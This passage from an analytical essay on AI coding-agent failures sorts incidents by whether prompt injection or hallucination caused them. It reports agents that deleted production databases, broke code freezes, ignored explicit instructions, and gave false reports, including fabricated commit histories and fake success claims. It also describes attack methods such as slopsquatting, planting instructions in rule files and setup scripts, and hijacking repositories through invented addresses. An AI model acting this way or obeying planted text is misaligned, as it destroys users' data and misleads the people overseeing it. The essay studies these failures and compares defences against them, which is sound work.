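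A similar report is harder to classify. In *Claude mixes up*, Dwyer describes Claude attributing its own messages to the user and giving itself permission to act. He blames the harness, which he thinks labels the model's internal reasoning as user text. If he is right, the model didn't hallucinate, because its context indicated that the user had agreed.

But the labels may have been correct. Ye and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that a model can judge who wrote a passage more by its style than by its label. A model could then mistake its own words for the user's even if the harness labeled them correctly. An investigator would need the raw input, including the labels, to decide between these explanations. Young's case would also be doubtful if the harness had inserted the messages.

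### The Cursor user's ten rounds

Akhond and colleagues illustrate their hallucination label with a post by a Cursor user. In the quoted passage, the user says the agent began making unrequested edits after more than ten rounds of dialogue, but doesn't identify anything it invented.

The timing suggests that instructions were lost. An agent can guess a missing fact wrongly in the first round, but instructions from that round can only drop out of the context later. A fault in Claude Code had similar symptoms. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a change shipped on 26 March 2026 was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session. A bug made the harness clear it on every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic says Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, which users saw as forgetfulness, repetition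 and odd tool choices.

That fault shows how easily a developer could blame the model for a problem in the harness, though it was in a different product and can't explain what happened in Cursor. The instructions may also have stayed in the context while the model gave them too little weight, or one early hallucination may have led to others.

Akhond and colleagues also quote a Claude Code user who had set the agent to ask before every git commit and found that it eventually began committing without asking in the same session. They coded that post as an ignored permission setting. The two users describe much the same drift, and the Cursor post may carry a different label only because its author wrote "hallucinate". Lost instructions seem a more likely cause of the Cursor agent's extra edits than hallucination. Repeating the requirements in the eleventh round would be an informal test. If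 the extra edits stopped, the agent probably hadn't been working from an invented requirement.

Some of the roughly 23 posts with this label may not involve unsafe actions, since bad code that nobody has run usually isn't one. Akhond and colleagues place the label under unsafe code generation, a category they define by risks in the generated code, as distinct from unauthorised file operations or damage to live systems.

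### Guesses about working code

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, reports a bug in one of his data sync functions. Claude applied its fix to that function and "preemptively" to three others that were working, leaving four broken functions instead of one.

The agent may have assumed that the other three functions had the same bug. Similar functions often share bugs, so this could have been a reasonable inference that proved wrong. The agent may also have been overeager and changed the functions as a precaution, without believing they were faulty. Meiklejohn complains elsewhere in the post that Claude would form theories before reading the error in the logs, which makes an unsupported guess more plausible but doesn't establish that one caused the damage.

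Issue #9551 is a doubtful case of hallucination for a different reason. An agent proposed deleting a working login system because of an eight-day-old rule file. Al Hasan and Biswas say that the agent didn't examine the production file that would have corrected its mistake, and they attribute the incident to both hallucination and a failure to retrieve the right context. The agent invented the fault in the login system if the rule file merely failed to mention the system, but not if the file described a broken one.

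Nothing was lost in this case. The person who filed the issue called it a near-disaster in the title, and the agent itself said "I would have broken a working production system". Al Hasan and Biswas still use it as an example of lost functionality, so their impact figures may include some harm from actions that were only planned.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a live database. Al Hasan and Biswas, citing press coverage, say that the agent ran unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live software. They blame the agent's inability to follow instructions and reason about the situation. Akhond and colleagues classified a Reddit post about a Replit agent deleting a live database as a destructive action, a category separate from hallucination.

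Neither study identifies a false fact that led to the Replit deletion. If the agent had believed that the database was empty or that the freeze had ended, it would have been hallucinating, but these accounts contain no evidence of either belief. The Fortune article that Al Hasan and Biswas cite quotes the agent's apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part". Like other such apologies, it is weak evidence of what the agent assumed beforehand. On this evidence, the agent broke a known rule, and the deletion should not be classed as a hallucination.

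The second deletion is a better candidate for damage from hallucination. It happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. When he came back from lunch, the production database was gone.

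According to a post by Crane on X, cited in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the live database volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. This also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

The agent was working on a staging task but deleted production data, so it may have mistaken the volume for a staging volume. If it assumed this without any evidence, it hallucinated, and knowing the correct fact would probably have stopped it. But what the agent guessed is unclear from the phrase in the headline. If the phrase comes from the agent's own explanation, it has the same weakness as the Replit apology.

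The agent's use of the token is a separate fault that can occur without hallucination. In issue #9637, a developer asked an agent to debug an authorisation error, and it searched the machine for credentials, took real secrets from a file and put them into a command that sent them to an outside service. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute that leak to the agent's failure to treat secrets as sensitive, a factor they found in 141 incidents. PocketOS could therefore have lost its database through hallucination, reckless use of credentials, or both. Hallucination is a plausible but unproven cause, so the case is a doubtful example of it.

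### Inventions after the damage

In issue #7268, a developer told the agent to keep the existing architecture of a data-collection layer. The agent rewrote it anyway, and the program crashed. The agent then invented a history of git commits to explain the crash, and later said it had tried to blame the user. Because the fabrication came after the crash, the damage is better attributed to the ignored instruction than to hallucination.

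A developer who believed a false history might also undo someone's working changes and leave the real fault in place. In issue #8549, the agent created a similar risk when it falsely claimed to have undone the forbidden configuration change and supported the claim by saying that git showed no differences. The developer lost hours to debugging the agent's mistakes, though it is unclear from the issue how much of that time was due to the false report.

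Taylor's *I Spent 140 Sessions Using Claude Code* offers better evidence of a false report because he checked the log of tool calls. After a database migration, Claude told him that all seven SQL files had applied without errors. The log showed that Claude had skipped one file and had never read the error log. The claim was a clear hallucination, but it didn't cause the omission. Taylor caught the omission before he moved on, and Claude then applied the missing file.

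A fault in the harness can lead a model to fabricate tool results. yurukusa (2026), who maintains safety add-ons for Claude Code, collected user reports of fabricated results and traced them to cancelled calls in parallel batches. The cancelled calls left empty results, and the model made up results to replace them. These are still hallucinations, since an empty result doesn't support a claim of success, but fixing the harness could prevent many of them.

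A hallucination can also waste a developer's time even when there is no earlier mistake to hide. While working with therealjhuber, Claude reported a prompt injection attempt in a file, then withdrew the claim after a text search found no such instruction. Fourteen minutes later it repeated the claim in a dialog box for choosing how to proceed, and he chose to investigate the injection first. When he asked whether the injection was real, Claude replied that it had made it up.

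### How the cases sort

| Case | False fact the agent may have relied on | Reported loss | Hallucination as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory (#12364) | The user's name | None described | Clear |
| Database tables (#8580) | Names of tables and functions | None described | Clear |
| Amazon package (#8549) | The package runs on Cloudflare Workers | Live service down | Clear, on the developer's account |
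| Monitoring loop | The user had asked for a change | Altered monitoring | Clear |
| Invented injection attempt | A file contained hostile instructions | Time | Clear |
| PocketOS | Perhaps that the volume was for staging | Live database and backups | Doubtful |
| Cursor after ten rounds | None identified | Unrequested edits | Doubtful |
| Claude's own messages as permission | The user had agreed | Unapproved actions | Doubtful |
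| Sync functions | Three working functions had a bug | Three more broken functions | Doubtful |
| Old rule file (#9551) | The login system was broken | None: a near miss | Doubtful |
| Replit | None identified | Live database | Mislabelled |
| Configuration file (#8549) | None identified | System failed to start | Mislabelled |
| False commit history (#7268) | None before the crash | Crashed program | Mislabelled |
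| Migration report | All seven files had applied | None: caught in time | Mislabelled: the claim followed the omission |

The objection is right about many of these reports. Hallucination clearly caused what happened in only five of the 14, and only one of those five did serious damage. Neither database deletion is among the five. The 14 are well-known or well-described cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often hallucination causes damage in general.

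The sorting is also less likely to count the most harmful hallucinations as clear cases. When a command fails because its path doesn't exist, the error message also shows that the agent invented the path. If the agent instead runs a valid command on the wrong database, there is no such evidence, and the developer learns only that the data is gone. We should therefore expect most clear cases to be harmless and most serious ones to be doubtful, even if hallucination often causes serious damage. The disputed Gemini CLI case also fits this pattern.

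### A wider set of file damage

Some reports probably describe hallucinations without using the word. Zhong and colleagues sorted 290 reports of file misuse by cause, with no separate category for hallucination. Their largest category for errors by the model is "wrong action", with 130 reports. The agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 of these, went beyond the request in 50, and used a tool incorrectly in 27, with some reports counted more than once. In another 56 reports the agent didn't follow instructions, and 21 involve prompt injection. The 290 reports include demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses as well as incidents, so the injection figure isn't a count of victims.

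Most hallucinations in this collection are probably among the 130 wrong actions, but many wrong actions do not require the agent to get a fact wrong. One agent changed the tests so that they would pass, and another searched the whole home directory for a file that the user had said was in the project. This group also includes the case in which an unescaped tilde led to the deletion of a home directory.

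In other reports, it is unclear whether the agent hallucinated. One agent was told to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. It may have hallucinated that it had created all the files, or it may have ignored the limit in the request and never considered who had created them. The published description doesn't include enough detail to tell which happened, so the 130 reports can't be used to count hallucinations.

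Zhong and colleagues also found that, in 11% of the reports where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, the agent misrepresented what had happened, for example with fake test results or made-up recovery steps. Made-up recovery steps are especially risky because a developer who follows them may overwrite data that was still recoverable. Across all causes, 40% of the reports with a known outcome described losses that were at least partly permanent.

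### Measuring insecure actions

Developer reports leave out the sessions that went well, so several researchers have observed agents doing ordinary work. In *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) ran an open-source agent, OpenHands, on 93 software setup tasks with each of five models. On average, 21% of the runs contained at least one insecure step. The newest model in the study was Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025, so the figure describes older models.

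Insecure steps are also a poor measure of hallucination, because an agent can take them while correctly understanding the files, the commands and the machine. The most common ones exposed sensitive information, such as by writing a database password into a script. Others gave every user full control of a file, ran a downloaded script without verifying it, or switched off a security check. An agent may also follow every rule about passwords and permissions and still delete the wrong folder because it invented a path.

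A second experiment in the same study supports the distinction. Kozak and colleagues repeated the insecure steps, this time reminding the models about good security practice. A reminder before the step corrected 65% of the insecure steps on average. The reminder contained no new facts about the machine, so in most of those cases the model already had the information it needed. An agent couldn't have learned from such a reminder which database a variable pointed to.

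The 21% figure probably underestimates insecurity. A language model classified more than 12,000 steps, and in a hand-labelled set of 500 it found only 11 of the 18 insecure ones, with no false alarms. The researchers had tuned its instructions on those same 500 steps, so it may have done worse on the rest. However, most of the insecure steps it missed were ambiguous and might have been acceptable in a test environment.

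The data also show insecure steps clustering in certain runs, as the earlier discussion suggested hallucinations might. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 42 steps per run, and 1.86% of its steps were insecure. If the steps were independent, the share of 42-step runs with at least one insecure step would be

1 − (1 − 0.0186)^42 ≈ 55%.

The model's 73 insecure steps fell in only 25 runs, so the actual share of runs affected was 27%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher rate of insecure steps, 3.07%, but only 20% of its runs were affected, partly because they averaged about 15 steps. Ranking models by their rate of insecure steps would therefore give a different order from ranking them by the share of runs affected.

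A test by the company Backslash Security comes closer to measuring false beliefs in current agents. The company let Claude Code read a fact, changed the fact without telling the agent, and then asked it to act. The test used Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in four ordinary setups, with auto mode on. The agents acted on the old value and wiped a production database in the test environment, wrote a production configuration with authentication disabled, put a withdrawn secret into a deployment script, and connected code to a retired database server.

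These errors came from stale information, though many developers would call them hallucinations. The agents had read the facts they relied on, and those facts were true at the time. Backslash Security designed the tests to produce this failure, so they don't show how often it happens in normal work. They do show that current models can destroy data by acting on outdated information, even without an attacker or a made-up fact.

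## Telling the two apart, and cases that are both

To tell prompt injection from hallucination, one can ask whether the agent would still have taken the unsafe action without the untrusted text in its context, and whether it would have done so if the context had included the fact it got wrong. This test follows from the definitions of the two causes, but none of the studies described so far uses it.

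| | Without the untrusted text, the agent would not have acted | Without the untrusted text, the agent would still have acted |
|---|---|---|
| **With the true fact, it would not have acted** | Both | Hallucination |
| **With the true fact, it would still have acted** | Prompt injection | Neither |

If the context contained no untrusted text at all, the case belongs in the right-hand column.

The answers show only what the action depended on, so each question also needs a condition. For the text question, the action must have served the wishes of whoever wrote the text. Suppose a stranger mistakenly reports that a folder holds only temporary files, and an agent working on the report deletes the folder. The agent wouldn't have deleted it without the report, but the stranger didn't want anyone to lose data. The agent acted on bad information, which is neither injection nor hallucination.

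The fact question applies only when the agent got a fact wrong and had nothing to support its version. The Backslash Security tests don't meet that condition because the agents had read the old value in the project, although the new value would presumably have changed the action.

When an outsider's text is involved, the test has to exclude the fact that an outsider wrote the instruction. An agent that knew this might refuse to obey, so counting it would classify a large share of injections as having both causes.

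Models don't always respond to the same input in the same way, so a single rerun can't answer either question. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in 90 of 100 runs with a stranger's comment in its context, and in 10 of 100 runs without the comment. If those rates are typical, at least (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 89% of the deletions in the first set depended on the comment. Injection is therefore much more likely to have caused the deletion that a developer reported, although nobody can tell whether that particular deletion depended on the comment.

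### What the logs have to contain

To tell whether text the agent read led to the action, an investigator needs the full, raw context from the step where the agent acted, with the source of each passage. A log of the web page as displayed would have left out the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI bug report. The investigator can then remove the suspect passage and run the step again, as Nakibly and Babo did when they gave each model the same items without the hidden comments.

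Answering the fact question requires the state of the outside world at the moment of the tool call, such as a folder listing or the value of an environment variable, and the tool output that the harness passed to the model. Checking later can give the wrong answer. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, compared the creation date of each software package with the time at which a model had named it. Someone had later registered packages under 25 of the names the models invented, so anyone who looked those names up now would conclude that the models had been right.

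### How the causes differ

| | Prompt injection | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the content | Text that someone else wrote | The model's own output |
| Adversary | An author whose wishes conflict with the developer's | None needed, though an attacker can prepare for the error |
| What makes the risk grow | Reading more untrusted text | Taking more steps without checking |
| Repeatability | The same text can work on many agents until someone removes it | Often varies between runs, but some inventions recur across models |
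| Traces | The planted text, if the log keeps it in raw form | A name or claim with no source in the log |

An agent can therefore be fairly safe from one cause and badly exposed to the other. An agent that takes 200 steps in a private repository reads little text written by strangers, so prompt injection is less of a risk, but it could assume something false at any step. A triage agent that labels 200 new issues has less opportunity to hallucinate, but it reads text from up to 200 strangers, any of whom could include a prompt injection.

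Hallucination is also harder to prove than prompt injection. A planted instruction is evidence of an attempted attack. To establish a hallucination, an investigator has to show that nothing in the agent's context supported the claim, and if the log has gaps, the missing entries may have supported it.

### Registering names that models invent

An attacker can exploit a hallucination without writing anything for the agent to read. In an attack known as slopsquatting, the attacker asks language models for code, collects the names of packages that don't exist, and registers malicious packages under those names. When a developer later asks a model a similar question and the model produces the same name, the package manager installs the attacker's package. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the study costs about $1,160 in model fees. Registration on npm and PyPI, the main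 registry for Python packages, is free.

Churilov's baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues (2025) of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In 576,000 code samples, those models invented 205,474 distinct package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Most of the invented names (81%) were each invented by only one model.

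In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in 2024. But DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, did no worse than the commercial ones, unlike the open-weight models tested in 2024. The test didn't cover agents that can look packages up, which may have lower rates.

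Such rates are easy to overstate. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave inflated figures of up to 6.1%, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as errors. A Python module can have a different name from the package that supplies it, so `import yaml` is correct even though the package is called PyYAML.

All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those are a single edit away from the name of a real package. A shared name is useful to an attacker because one registration can reach users of several companies' models. However, npm doesn't let outsiders register four of the 104, because they fall under a prefix that belongs to an organisation.

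About six months after the test, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, so their purpose is unknown. Researchers also register such names. Aikido, a security company, describes a harmless package that a researcher named Lanyado published to prove that the strategy works.

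Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident during those six months, and the names on it were registered no more often than the rest. The sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the test, which the registries had since removed. A model may have learned such a name from pages written while the package existed, in which case the name is outdated rather than invented.

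Under the two-question test, slopsquatting counts as hallucination even though it involves an attacker. The attacker writes no instruction for the model to obey, and the installation would not have happened if the model had used the correct package name. The attacker changes the result of the model's error. Until someone registers the made-up name, the installation command fails and the developer sees an error message. Once the attacker registers it, the same command installs the attacker's package.

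A package can also exist and still be the wrong guess. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that developers run on their own machines and found that half of the names they hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. In those cases, the false claim is that the package does what the developer needs. The paper's 300 prompts included direct bait, so the share of existing names could differ in ordinary work.

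A language model invented the package name react-codeshift, which then spread to many agents. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces the name to a change on 17 October 2025 that added 47 agent skills written by the model. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the skills, mostly by duplicating the whole project, until 237 GitHub repositories contained a command to run the nonexistent package.

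Eriksen, who works at Aikido, registered an empty package under that name on 14 January 2026. It got about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automated scanners fetch it. It then continued to get one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who is downloading.

The agents in this case read the package name in a skill that their developers had installed, so their context supported it, and there is no sign that the skill's author meant any harm. Although another model had hallucinated the name, the step where an agent runs the command belongs under "neither". Even a model that never invents package names would run the command unless it checked the registry.

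### An invented address with instructions behind it

In a case with both causes, the agent invents something and then obeys text it would otherwise never have seen. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

Developers often ask an agent to clone, or download, a project by its short name, as in "clone librepods". A GitHub address also includes the owner's name, and nobody could work out from "librepods" that the owner is kavishdevar. In the researchers' tests, models made up the owner for 92% of recent popular repositories.

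The attacker asks models for the address many times, finds the wrong owner they name most often, and registers a repository under that name with instructions for agents in it. When a developer's agent makes the same mistake, it downloads the attacker's repository, reads the instructions and may carry them out.

Spira and colleagues tried the attack 20 times on each of several coding tools. The table gives the results for attacks meant to run the attacker's code.

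| Tool and model | Fetched the attacker's repository | Also ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The attack's success rate is the chance that the tool invents the attacker's address multiplied by the chance that it obeys the text found there. For Cursor this is 7/20 × 5/7 = 25%. Copilot Chat fetched the wrong repository in seven of 20 attempts and obeyed the instructions all seven times, while Cursor CLI usually fetched it but obeyed in about a third of those cases. With only 20 attempts per tool, these differences are uncertain, and newer models may behave differently.

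Removing either the hallucination or the injection would have stopped the attack. If the agent had used the right owner's name, it would never have read the attacker's text. Without that text, the developer would still have ended up with the wrong project, but the attacker's code would not have run.

### PackHallu: an injection that looks like a hallucination

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call their method PackHallu in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. The attacker picks a package, registers it, and inserts an instruction to use it into a rule file that developers might download and reuse. The agent doesn't invent the package, despite the method's name.

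The researchers built imitations of ten real packages, such as numpy_hl for the mathematics package numpy, and hosted them on a private registry. Each imitation worked like the original but also printed a message to prove that it had run. PackHallu then refined the injected instruction over 20 rounds. In each round, a language model criticised and rewrote the current versions, and a simulated coding agent tried every new version on ten programming tasks. The five versions that most often led the agent to mention the planted package went into the next round. The researchers then tested real agents with approval prompts switched off.

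Across five models and five packages, agents imported the planted package in 79% of the tasks where they would normally have imported the real one. The planted code ran in 68% of the tasks where the program would normally have worked. The paper compares the 79% with 15% for a hand-written injection. TAP, an older automated method, is a fairer comparison and averages about 45% across the same published results.

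The 79% comes from tasks that asked for a single new file. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing project, agents imported the planted package in only 19%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code dilutes the instruction. Much everyday work with coding agents involves existing projects, so the 19% is probably more representative.

Agents also resisted more when the real package was widely used. The researchers suspect that models know how to use popular packages correctly because they have seen them so often in training. If so, knowing a package well gives some protection against injection as well as hallucination.

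Wang and colleagues examined the complete records of 87 runs in which Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, received an instruction to replace numpy. The attack succeeded in 27 runs. In 22 of those, the agent cited the rule file as its reason. In three, it recognised the instruction as an attack but complied anyway, and in the other two it used the planted package without comment.

A developer who saw only the finished code from those two silent runs would probably conclude that the model had made up a package. Asking the text question gives the right answer, because the same agent imports numpy when the instruction is missing. The researchers' measure includes this test by counting only tasks where the agent chose the real package without the attack.

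In 33 of the failed attacks, the agent did import the planted package. The package wasn't installed, so the import produced an error, and the agent went back to numpy without trying to install it. Error messages stop many hallucinations in the same way. If the package had already been on the machine, as many as 60 of the 87 attacks (69%) might have succeeded.

Planted text in a rule file is hard to find even when the file is available, because the rest of the file is also instructions. Of the five detectors the researchers tested, the one that missed the fewest malicious files missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless files.

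### Setup instructions that lead to hidden code

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code for 0DIN, Mozilla's network for investigating AI security flaws. Every file in the malicious project looks ordinary. A developer downloads the project and asks the agent to get it running. The agent installs the required packages and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message. The message contains an instruction for the user to run an initialisation command first, and the agent runs that command.

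That command starts a script that looks up a text record under a domain the attacker controls and executes whatever the record contains. In the demonstration, the record opened a connection that let the attacker type commands as the developer. The developer saw two lines of output, an initialisation message and a message that the environment was ready. The write-up describes a working demonstration and reports no success rate or victims.

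Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, and the answer to the text question supports that label. Without the setup instructions and the error message, the agent would have had no reason to run the command, and running it did what the attacker wanted.

It is an unusual injection, though, because the text contained no instruction outside the developer's request. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the harmful actions as ones the developer never explicitly authorised. That is true of the attacker's connection, but initialising a program is a normal part of getting it to run. A person following the same instructions could easily have fallen for them. If the record behind the command had been harmless, the same text would have been good documentation. The case is therefore a borderline example of prompt injection,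 similar to the planted test files that Zhu and colleagues used, where the danger was in code rather than in a message to the model.

This is a case of prompt injection alone, because the attacker deceived the agent and the agent made nothing up. The agent would presumably have stopped if it had known what the record contained, but the project's instructions and the error message both supported its assumption that this was routine setup.

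A log of the agent's context would show only harmless text. The attacker can change the record at any time, so an investigator who looks it up a week later might find nothing. The investigator would need a copy of the reply the script received at the time.

### Mistaking its own words for the user's

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst typos. The agent found five, then wrote itself a message saying that the typos were intentional and ending "Please deploy". It published the article with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent said that he had written the message. It then corrected the typos and republished the article, so the harm was slight.

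Other people have reported similar behaviour. Young's monitoring loop case, described earlier, is one example. *Who Said What to Whom* (Nwaneri, 2026) discusses another, from a screenshot that a different developer had posted on X two days earlier. The behaviour itself is credible because the reports come from different people. However, they all concern Claude Code and rest on screenshots and descriptions without the raw input, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is or what causes it.

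Dwyer argues that this fault is "categorically distinct" from hallucination and complains that people misdiagnose it. It isn't prompt injection, because no outsider wrote anything, although the agent did treat text without authority as a command. The agent probably published the article only because it misattributed the message to Dwyer, so the case is a hallucination unless, as Dwyer suspects, the harness had labelled the message as his.

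The agent's later insistence that Dwyer had written the message doesn't help distinguish prompt injection from hallucination. The agent was reading the same conversation history when he asked, so it could have repeated the mistake in either case.

### Why broken instructions belong under "neither"

Constraint violations are the most frequently reported failure in the counts given earlier, and most of them should be classed as neither prompt injection nor hallucination unless a log contains evidence of one or the other. Akhond and colleagues quote a Reddit user who would tell an agent to find the cause of a problem, with "no code changes allowed". The user estimated that it started editing code anyway about half the time. The user doesn't mention any text from an outsider, and the agent wasn't missing a fact, because the instruction itself ruled out edits.

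An agent that loses an instruction from its context isn't hallucinating either, so such a case also stays under "neither", even though restoring the instruction might have prevented the edit.

A log can change how a case is classified. Another user in the same study had told Cursor never to push code to GitHub, but it occasionally pushed anyway. A push would count as hallucination if the log showed the agent citing permission that the user never gave, or as injection if the code contained a comment with instructions for agents to push their work.

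The test applies to single actions, because one session can contain several failures with different causes. In the Cloudflare Workers incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, the forbidden configuration change counts as neither prompt injection nor hallucination, while the unsuitable package counts as hallucination.

### Does the cause matter?

There is a good argument that the distinction has little practical value. Akhond and colleagues attribute seven of their ten categories of problem to the system around the model. They say that unauthorised file access typically occurred because the tool carried out the model's actions without enforcing the developer's access controls. A harness that refused to delete anything outside the project would have protected the developer whether the deletion resulted from a prompt injection, a hallucinated folder, or an ignored instruction, and it would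 not have needed a log or a theory about the cause.

Developers' advice to each other fits this view, because the most common suggestions can help whatever the cause. Among 1,318 Reddit comments with practical advice, the three most common suggestions were to restrict the tool's settings (345 comments), to review its code by hand (239) and to keep the work under version control (232).

The seven-in-ten figure is weaker support than it seems, because five of the ten categories concern privacy. These include unclear data policies and the collection of usage data, neither of which requires an agent to have done anything unsafe. A system can also be at fault for failing to stop an action it did not start. For example, a harness's failure to block a deletion doesn't explain why the agent attempted it.

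The argument about blocking holds for actions that are never acceptable, but much of an agent's work isn't like that. Agents install packages all the time, for example, and a harness that refused every installation would be of little use. The harness has to tell good packages from bad ones, and the right check depends on the cause. Looking the name up in the registry catches a made-up name that nobody has registered, but it doesn't catch slopsquatting or PackHallu, because in both cases the attacker has already registered the package.

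Supplying facts also helps only against hallucination. The attack by Spira and colleagues depends on the agent guessing a repository's address, and a developer who gives the full address removes that guess. Facts about the project wouldn't have made the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI bug report less dangerous, because an agent that obeyed it wouldn't have been filling in a missing detail.

A developer who switches to a stronger model to get fewer invented packages could become more exposed to a malicious rule file. Wang and colleagues found that, with the harness held constant, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable to PackHallu. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, imported the planted packages in 23% to 50% of tasks, depending on the package, while the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 95% to 100%. The researchers attribute this to stronger models following rule files more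 faithfully.

That pattern has exceptions. GPT-5.5 imported the numpy imitation in only 39% of tasks. When Nakibly and Babo replayed hidden GitHub comments, only one model, a small one, obeyed them. Strong models may obey a rule file more readily than a stranger's comment, which would be reasonable as long as the developer knows what is in the file.

The cause also determines what a developer has to repair. Suppose two developers each find an unfamiliar package in their code. In one project, the model invented the name, nobody had registered it, and the installation failed. That developer only has to correct the line. In the other project, a downloaded rule file named the package, and the installation worked. That developer has to treat the machine as compromised and remove the instruction from the rule file so that the harness doesn't load it again in the next session. Other people who downloaded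 the file also need a warning.

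## Which safeguards stop which failure

The most common advice in the Reddit comments that Akhond and colleagues analysed was to restrict the tool's settings, review its code by hand and keep the work under version control. Protecting sensitive files came up in 143 of the 1,318 comments with usable advice, and sandboxing in 105. One developer wrote, "Run Claude in a dedicated user, remove access for those files".

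These counts measure popularity, and the study didn't test whether the advice works. Many of the comments also respond to privacy complaints. The study's 13 strategies don't include filtering text from outsiders or checking that a package or folder exists, which are the most direct measures against prompt injection and hallucination, respectively. Developers often don't know what caused a failure, so it makes sense that they prefer general measures.

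### Comparing defences on the same attacks

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, compared several safeguards on 340 attacks. They gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna real GitHub issues to fix, and paired the issues with 85 malicious goals, such as deleting a system file or sending data to an attacker's server. Each goal had four versions:

- an instruction in the task description to run a harmful command
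- an instruction to run a script that the attacker had planted
- a tool that secretly did more than its description said
- a repository whose tests ran the attacker's code

The two versions with instructions are prompt injection. The malicious tool and the poisoned tests can do harm without any message to the model.

AgentBouncer, the researchers' own system, checks system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It holds each call until it has decided whether to allow it. Preset rules and a cache of earlier decisions settle nearly all calls, and a language model assesses how necessary and safe the rest are. An average task produced about 28,000 calls, and about eight went to the model. In one attack, a tool for checking patches tried to delete a system file in the background. AgentBouncer blocked only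 the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

| Defence | Successful attacks, instruction in task description | Successful attacks, all 340 | Harmless tool calls that failed | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.4% | None | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules for commands (AgentSpec) | 5.9% | 28.8% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Filter on the opening prompt (LlamaGuard-Prompt) | 50.6% | 84.1% | None | 75.3% |
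| Filter on each tool call (LlamaGuard-Tool) | 0% | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| Plan and validator (Drift) | 34.1% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| Monitor that stops programs afterwards (AgentSentinel) | 16.5% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.9% | 10.6% | 0.25% | 72.9% |

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that otherwise took about a minute. Most attacks that still worked were partial steps that don't look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Joos and Pradel adapted some of the rival systems to their own test agent, so those systems might do better in their original settings. Every attack involved planted text or code, so the results don't show how well any defence handles a fact the agent made up.

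### Filtering or labelling untrusted text

A filter examines text before the model reads it and either removes suspicious passages or labels them. A simple filter removes hidden comments from GitHub issues but leaves visible instructions in place. Claude Code's auto mode scans files, web pages and command output for attempts to hijack the agent. When it finds one, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The text stays in the context, so a false alarm loses no information, but if the attack is real, the model can still follow the malicious instructions.

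Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the filter together with auto mode's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without these safeguards, so there were very few attacks for the filter and reviewer to stop. The test is therefore only weak evidence that the filter works, though it is good evidence that the models resisted these attacks.

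In Joos and Pradel's comparison, a filter on the opening prompt roughly halved the success rate of attacks placed in the task description. It did this by refusing the whole task, and the agent solved only 41% of the issues under those attacks. The filter stopped almost none of the attacks that came through malicious tools or poisoned tests.

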